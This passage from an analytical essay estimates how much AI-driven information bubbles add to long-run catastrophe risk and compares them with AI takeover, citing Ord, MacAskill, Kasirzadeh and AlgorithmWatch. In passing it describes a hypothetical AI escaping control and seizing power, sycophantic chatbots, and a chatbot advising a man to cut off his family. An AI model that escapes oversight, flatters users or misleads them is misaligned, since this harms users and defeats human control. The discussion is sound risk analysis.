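Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would raise V by 2 per cent (0.51 ÷ 0.50). The whole problem of bubbles is therefore equivalent to less than a third of a percentage point of catastrophe risk on the first row, and to four and a half points on the last. People could reasonably hold either set of assumptions. Somebody who thinks that closed communities usually lose their members or change their minds will put persistence even lower than 20 per cent. At 2 per cent, V falls by only 0.06 per cent on the first row.

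The example also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the influence affected. That would be about right if each group received its own share of the galaxies to use as it liked. It would be wrong if the whole world voted on one plan, because a united bloc with a fifth of the votes could then decide everything, or could lose every time and do no harm. Trade between groups could also make the loss much smaller.

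### Making other disasters more likely

Even temporary bubbles could do lasting harm by raising other risks. In *The Precipice*, Ord's main example of such a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war might not kill everyone, but it could lead countries to build worse weapons and stop cooperating against other dangers. Ord guessed that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. He put the total risk at one in six, so by his estimates great-power war contributes more than a percentage point, which is more than he attributed to many of the disasters that could destroy humanity directly.

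The same test can be applied to bubbles by estimating the risk of catastrophe with and without mass withdrawal. The difference is withdrawal's contribution. Suppose mass withdrawal would add one percentage point to the risk, and its probability is again 30 per cent. The expected addition is 0.3 points, so S falls from 50 to 49.7 per cent and V falls by 0.6 per cent, the same as in the first row of the table. If bubbles harmed both S and F this much, V would fall by about 1.2 per cent.

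An addition of 0.3 percentage points is large compared with the risk of extinction from natural causes. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord points out that humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would almost certainly not have happened if asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards posed much of a threat. He concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century, or 0.05 percentage points. Humans have no such record of living with AI-mediated bubbles, so this argument can't show that they are safe, though the lack of a record doesn't show that they are dangerous either.

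Withdrawal could also add one percentage point of risk without causing any particular disaster. If the total risk is 50 per cent, it would add a point by making every kind of catastrophe just 2 per cent more likely than before (0.5 × 1.02 = 0.51).

### Many small harms and one shock

Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture of AI risk "decisive" for this reason. For example, a superintelligent system might escape control and kill everyone. Kasirzadeh defends an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and trust until they are so fragile that a modest shock sets off a chain of failures from which civilisation never recovers.

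Bubbles fit the accumulative picture much better than the decisive one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, similarly describes the erosion of shared knowledge as something no single AI product would cause. Its examples include "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people find it so hard to tell true from false that they stop trying. Checking then becomes more necessary, but people trust the checkers less. Someone who has given up in this way might find a bubble very attractive.

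Suppose the world faces ten severe shocks over the next century, such as pandemics, financial crashes and wars. If a resilient society has a 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing permanently after each one, it has about a 5 per cent chance of collapsing at some point (1 − 0.995¹⁰). If the accumulated harms raise the chance per shock to 1 per cent, the overall risk rises to nearly 10 per cent. People would probably blame such a collapse on the pandemic or war that triggered it and overlook the harms that had made society less resilient.

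This makes it hard to say how much of the risk is due to bubbles. Suppose a collapse happens only if both the public distrusts its government and the electricity grid is fragile. Fixing either problem would prevent the collapse, so each fix could be credited with the full benefit, and adding the two together would count it twice. Estimates for separate risk factors can therefore add up to more than the total risk, and a large estimate for bubbles doesn't mean that other causes are unimportant.

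Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also holds only if the damage accumulates faster than people repair it. After many past crises, governments introduced new rules, and people learned whom not to trust. People living in bubbles might learn less from each shock because they would disagree about what had happened. That is plausible, but Kasirzadeh supports the hypothesis with scenarios and systems analysis, not measurements of declining resilience.

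### Extinction and takeover compared

People who expect the effects of present actions to fade over time usually make an exception for extinction. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than they think. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another intelligent species would probably evolve in time and build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

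On those figures, there is about a 25 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that nobody would take humanity's place. If we have no idea whether the replacements would be better or worse than us, we should therefore think preventing extinction is worth about 75 per cent less for the long run than if the universe were certain to stay empty without us. It would still be worth a great deal, including to the people who would otherwise die.

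MacAskill's argument has a more awkward consequence for people who worry about AI takeover but dismiss bubbles. AI systems that took over would probably build their own civilisation, so takeover would be a long-run disaster only if that civilisation were worse than one humans controlled. People who think nobody can judge how good the distant future would be therefore have no more long-run reason to fear takeover than to fear bubbles.

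They could fairly reply that an AI seeking to fill the galaxy with paperclips differs far more from a thoughtful human than the homeschooling parents do. The parents love their children and would recognise many of the same things as good. So takeover probably destroys a larger share of value in the cases where it happens, and people can be more confident that it is bad. MacAskill grants that human futures may resemble one another more than they resemble AI ones, but still expects human futures to vary dramatically in value.

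### When one person's bubble is everyone's

A dictatorship resembles mass withdrawal more closely than extinction does, because people survive in both cases but the wrong values may shape what happens next. MacAskill thinks a dictator's rule would probably be worse than rule by an average person. The people most likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. With only one ruler, groups with different values could no longer improve the outcome by trading with each other.

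Concentrated power also changes how much harm a bubble can do. If a fifth of people live in bubbles and influence is widely spread, those people might hold 20 per cent of it. If one person holds all the influence, the share held in bubbles is either zero or 100 per cent, though it would still average 20 per cent if the ruler were chosen by lottery. Real rulers are probably more likely than average to live in a bubble, because they attract flatterers and a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. A dictator's mistakes could also last much longer than a congregation's, because AI-run police and institutions could enforce them on everyone. In the worked example, raising the chance of persistence from 20 to 100 per cent makes the loss five times as large.

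Preventing a dictatorship would therefore remove some of the worst ways bubbles could matter. Other groups could still criticise a mistaken community, trade with it or offer its children somewhere else to live. Opening bubbles might also help prevent a dictatorship, since people who hear about a power grab can resist it. But a would-be dictator who controls enough AI systems may not need the public's support, in which case even a well-informed public might be unable to stop the power grab.

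### The case for high priority

The best argument for making epistemic harm a priority is that people need good judgement to deal with every other danger. Yang and colleagues argue that humanity's ability to handle risks of all kinds, including those unrelated to AI, may depend on how epistemically resilient its institutions are. They identify three causes of decline: persuasion and manipulation; cognitive offloading, in which people let AI do their thinking and become worse at it; and feedback between people and AI systems that narrows what both can draw on. They expect these causes to strengthen one another and warn that it may be critical to act before people lose the capacity to respond.

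On this argument, an information problem can deserve attention even if it never directly kills anyone. Suppose a government has to decide whether to shut down a dangerous AI model. If officials and voters have heard from their AI assistants for years that warnings about such models are hysterical, the decision may come too late. Work on shutting models down safely would then achieve less than it should have.

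However, the argument covers far more than bubbles. A person can hand all her thinking to an assistant that gives her balanced news, and foreign propagandists can deceive people who read a wide range of news. Someone could therefore accept everything Yang and colleagues say about epistemic decline and still think bubbles account for only a small part of it.

Many experts worry about personalised information in particular. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025, on 24 kinds of AI risk. One was "loss of consensus reality", in which highly personalised AI-generated misinformation creates filter bubbles that match people's existing beliefs. When asked which three kinds of risk most concerned them over the next five years, 21.6 per cent of the experts included this one, the same share as chose dangerous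 AI capabilities. Slightly more chose power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), the most common choice.

One expert wrote, "Without consensus reality, you can't have functioning markets, democracies, or international law." Another, discussing false information more generally, thought AI could add only limited harm because people already know little and already believe misleading television news.

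The survey is weaker evidence about the far future. It covered only the years to 2030, and it counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, but humanity could recover from most catastrophes of this kind. When the experts rated severity, false information made the top five but the loss of consensus reality did not. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, and the paper notes that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do.

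### The case for low priority

Bubbles might not spread in time to matter. The worked example uses a 30 per cent chance of mass withdrawal but includes no date for it. If AI systems seize power in 2030, a wave of withdrawal that would have begun in 2040 makes no difference. If half of the 30 per cent falls after the most dangerous period has ended, the expected addition to catastrophe risk halves, and the resulting loss of V falls from 0.6 to 0.3 per cent. AI progress has been very fast, while only about one person in a hundred gets news mainly from a chatbot, so the most dangerous choices could well come before mass withdrawal.

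A slower AI transition would give bubbles more time to spread, but it would probably also give people more time to deal with misaligned AI. The worlds in which bubbles matter most may therefore be somewhat safer in other ways. Someone who thinks takeover is likely within five years should mostly work on preventing it, while someone who expects humanity to keep control for decades has more reason to work on how people will use that control.

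The idea that the present is an unusually important time is disputed. MacAskill once argued that our era is very unlikely to be especially influential over the rest of history. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, criticises his arguments and finds important ambiguities in his definition of an influential time. If MacAskill's earlier view is right, a temporary spread of information bubbles is unlikely to coincide with a uniquely important choice. He now expects much about the future to be settled this century, but that forecast depends on AI causing extremely rapid technological progress.

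It is also uncertain whether AI will make people's reasoning worse overall. Yang and colleagues themselves think AI could be an unprecedented way to improve it, but don't expect this to happen by default. A billion people with honest, well-informed assistants might be what Ord calls a "security factor", something that lowers existential risk.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that widespread personal AI would lower V by 0.6 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it would raise V by the same amount. The expected loss would then be 0.12 per cent, a fifth of the original figure. This lowers the value of trying to prevent all use of such systems. It lowers the value of research much less, because research might show which designs cause the harm, and developers could then avoid those and keep the rest.

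### Should anyone do this calculation?

Some critics think this way of setting priorities is a mistake. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain why AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, rejects it. They take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter. But they object to multiplying a guessed probability by the value of an enormous future, because almost any present concern then looks unimportant beside a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

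Loi and colleagues think the numbers create a false impression of precision. Many past tosses support the claim that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but a 35 per cent chance of AI takeover is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. They also think the method only appears neutral. It can easily account for deaths and lost value but struggles to account for dignity or violated rights, so it favours moral views that treat all harms as quantities.

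The worked example supports part of this criticism. Two changes that reasonable people could defend made its answer 15 times larger, and nobody has data that would show which answer is closer to the truth. A 0.6 per cent fall in V is therefore too uncertain to justify funding or abandoning a programme. But people who refuse to use numbers still have to decide what to work on, and their decision still depends on how likely they think each danger is. The calculation at least shows that people who disagree about bubbles should argue about persistence and influence more than about, say, the exact number of chatbot users.

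Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes, which directly concerns bubbles. In their example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, making countries less able to cooperate and therefore unable to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) similarly argues that existing frameworks for AI risk were not designed to capture how AI can weaken institutions, and lists the reinforcement of people's beliefs among the threats.

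Such neglect could arise from judging each route to a disaster separately. A chain of four steps, each with an even chance of happening, has only about a 6 per cent chance of completing, as do the first four links of the argument about bubbles, so an analyst might reasonably set it aside. But if ten independent chains like this led to the same disaster, the chance that at least one would complete is about 48 per cent. Real chains share many of their steps, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the general danger shouldn't be rejected just because each detailed story is improbable. The same applies to AI takeover, which could also happen in many ways.

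AlgorithmWatch prefers to start from people's rights and examine the concrete effects of particular systems. For bubbles, that would shift attention from the far future to, for example, a child whose parents now let an AI read all her messages. Whether they may do so is a question about her rights, and the answer doesn't depend on the long-run effects of bubbles. A rights-based approach would be less useful for deciding whether to spend the next million pounds on her case or on preventing a pandemic.

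Criticism also comes from within longtermist philosophy. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) suggests that long-run effects determine the best choice in fewer situations than many longtermists suppose. They may well not determine the best choice about bubbles, because the long-run effects of bubbles are so uncertain. If so, governments and companies should base their decisions about bubbles mostly on the harm to people alive now, such as Eugene Torres, who cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice.

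### What extra effort could achieve

How much good another person or another million dollars would do depends on the size of the problem, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much of it a given effort would solve. MacAskill expects the quality of the long-run future to be more neglected than survival, because nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but few people have selfish reasons to care how well distant galaxies are used. He considers tractability the strongest argument against his view, and says it is why he isn't confident that work on flourishing should come before work on survival.

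Funding gives a rough idea of how much neglect could matter. According to Loi and colleagues, the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Suppose, as a guess, that work on the long-run effects of bubbles has received $1 million, and that each doubling of a problem's funding solves the same share of it. Another $1 million would double the funding for work on bubbles but increase the funding for alignment by only 0.3 per cent, so it would solve about 230 times as large a share of the bubble problem as of the alignment problem.

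The alignment problem is much bigger, though. On Greenblatt's figures, eliminating AI takeover would raise S from 50 to about 85 per cent, and V by 70 per cent. In the worked example, bubbles reduce V by about 1.2 per cent if they lower both S and F, so takeover matters nearly 60 times as much. If the two problems were equally tractable, the extra million would do about four times as much good spent on bubbles as on alignment (230 ÷ 60).

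Bubbles are probably harder to reduce than takeover risk, because most remedies that respect people's freedom are weak against someone who wants to stay in a bubble. If they were more than four times as hard to reduce, $1 million would do more good in alignment. The comparison depends just as much on the guess about how much is already spent on the problem. Schools, libraries, newspapers and public broadcasters all spend money on keeping people informed, and companies already pay engineers to make chatbots less sycophantic. If even $10 million of this spending counts as work on bubbles, the advantage of funding that work over alignment disappears.

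The *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* survey does not measure how well any remedy would work. A more useful comparison is between the share of the harm a remedy prevents and an equally valuable cut in catastrophe risk. Cutting that risk by a tenth of a percentage point raises V by 0.2 per cent. A remedy for bubbles would match this by preventing about a sixth of the 1.2 per cent loss. If bubbles instead affected 60 per cent of influence and always persisted, the loss would be larger, and preventing about a fiftieth of it would be enough.

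Some projects would address both information bubbles and AI takeover, such as research on how to train AI systems to be reliably honest and how to detect when they no longer are. An assistant that tells its user she is wrong about a vaccine needs some of the same honesty as one that tells its developer a safety test has failed.
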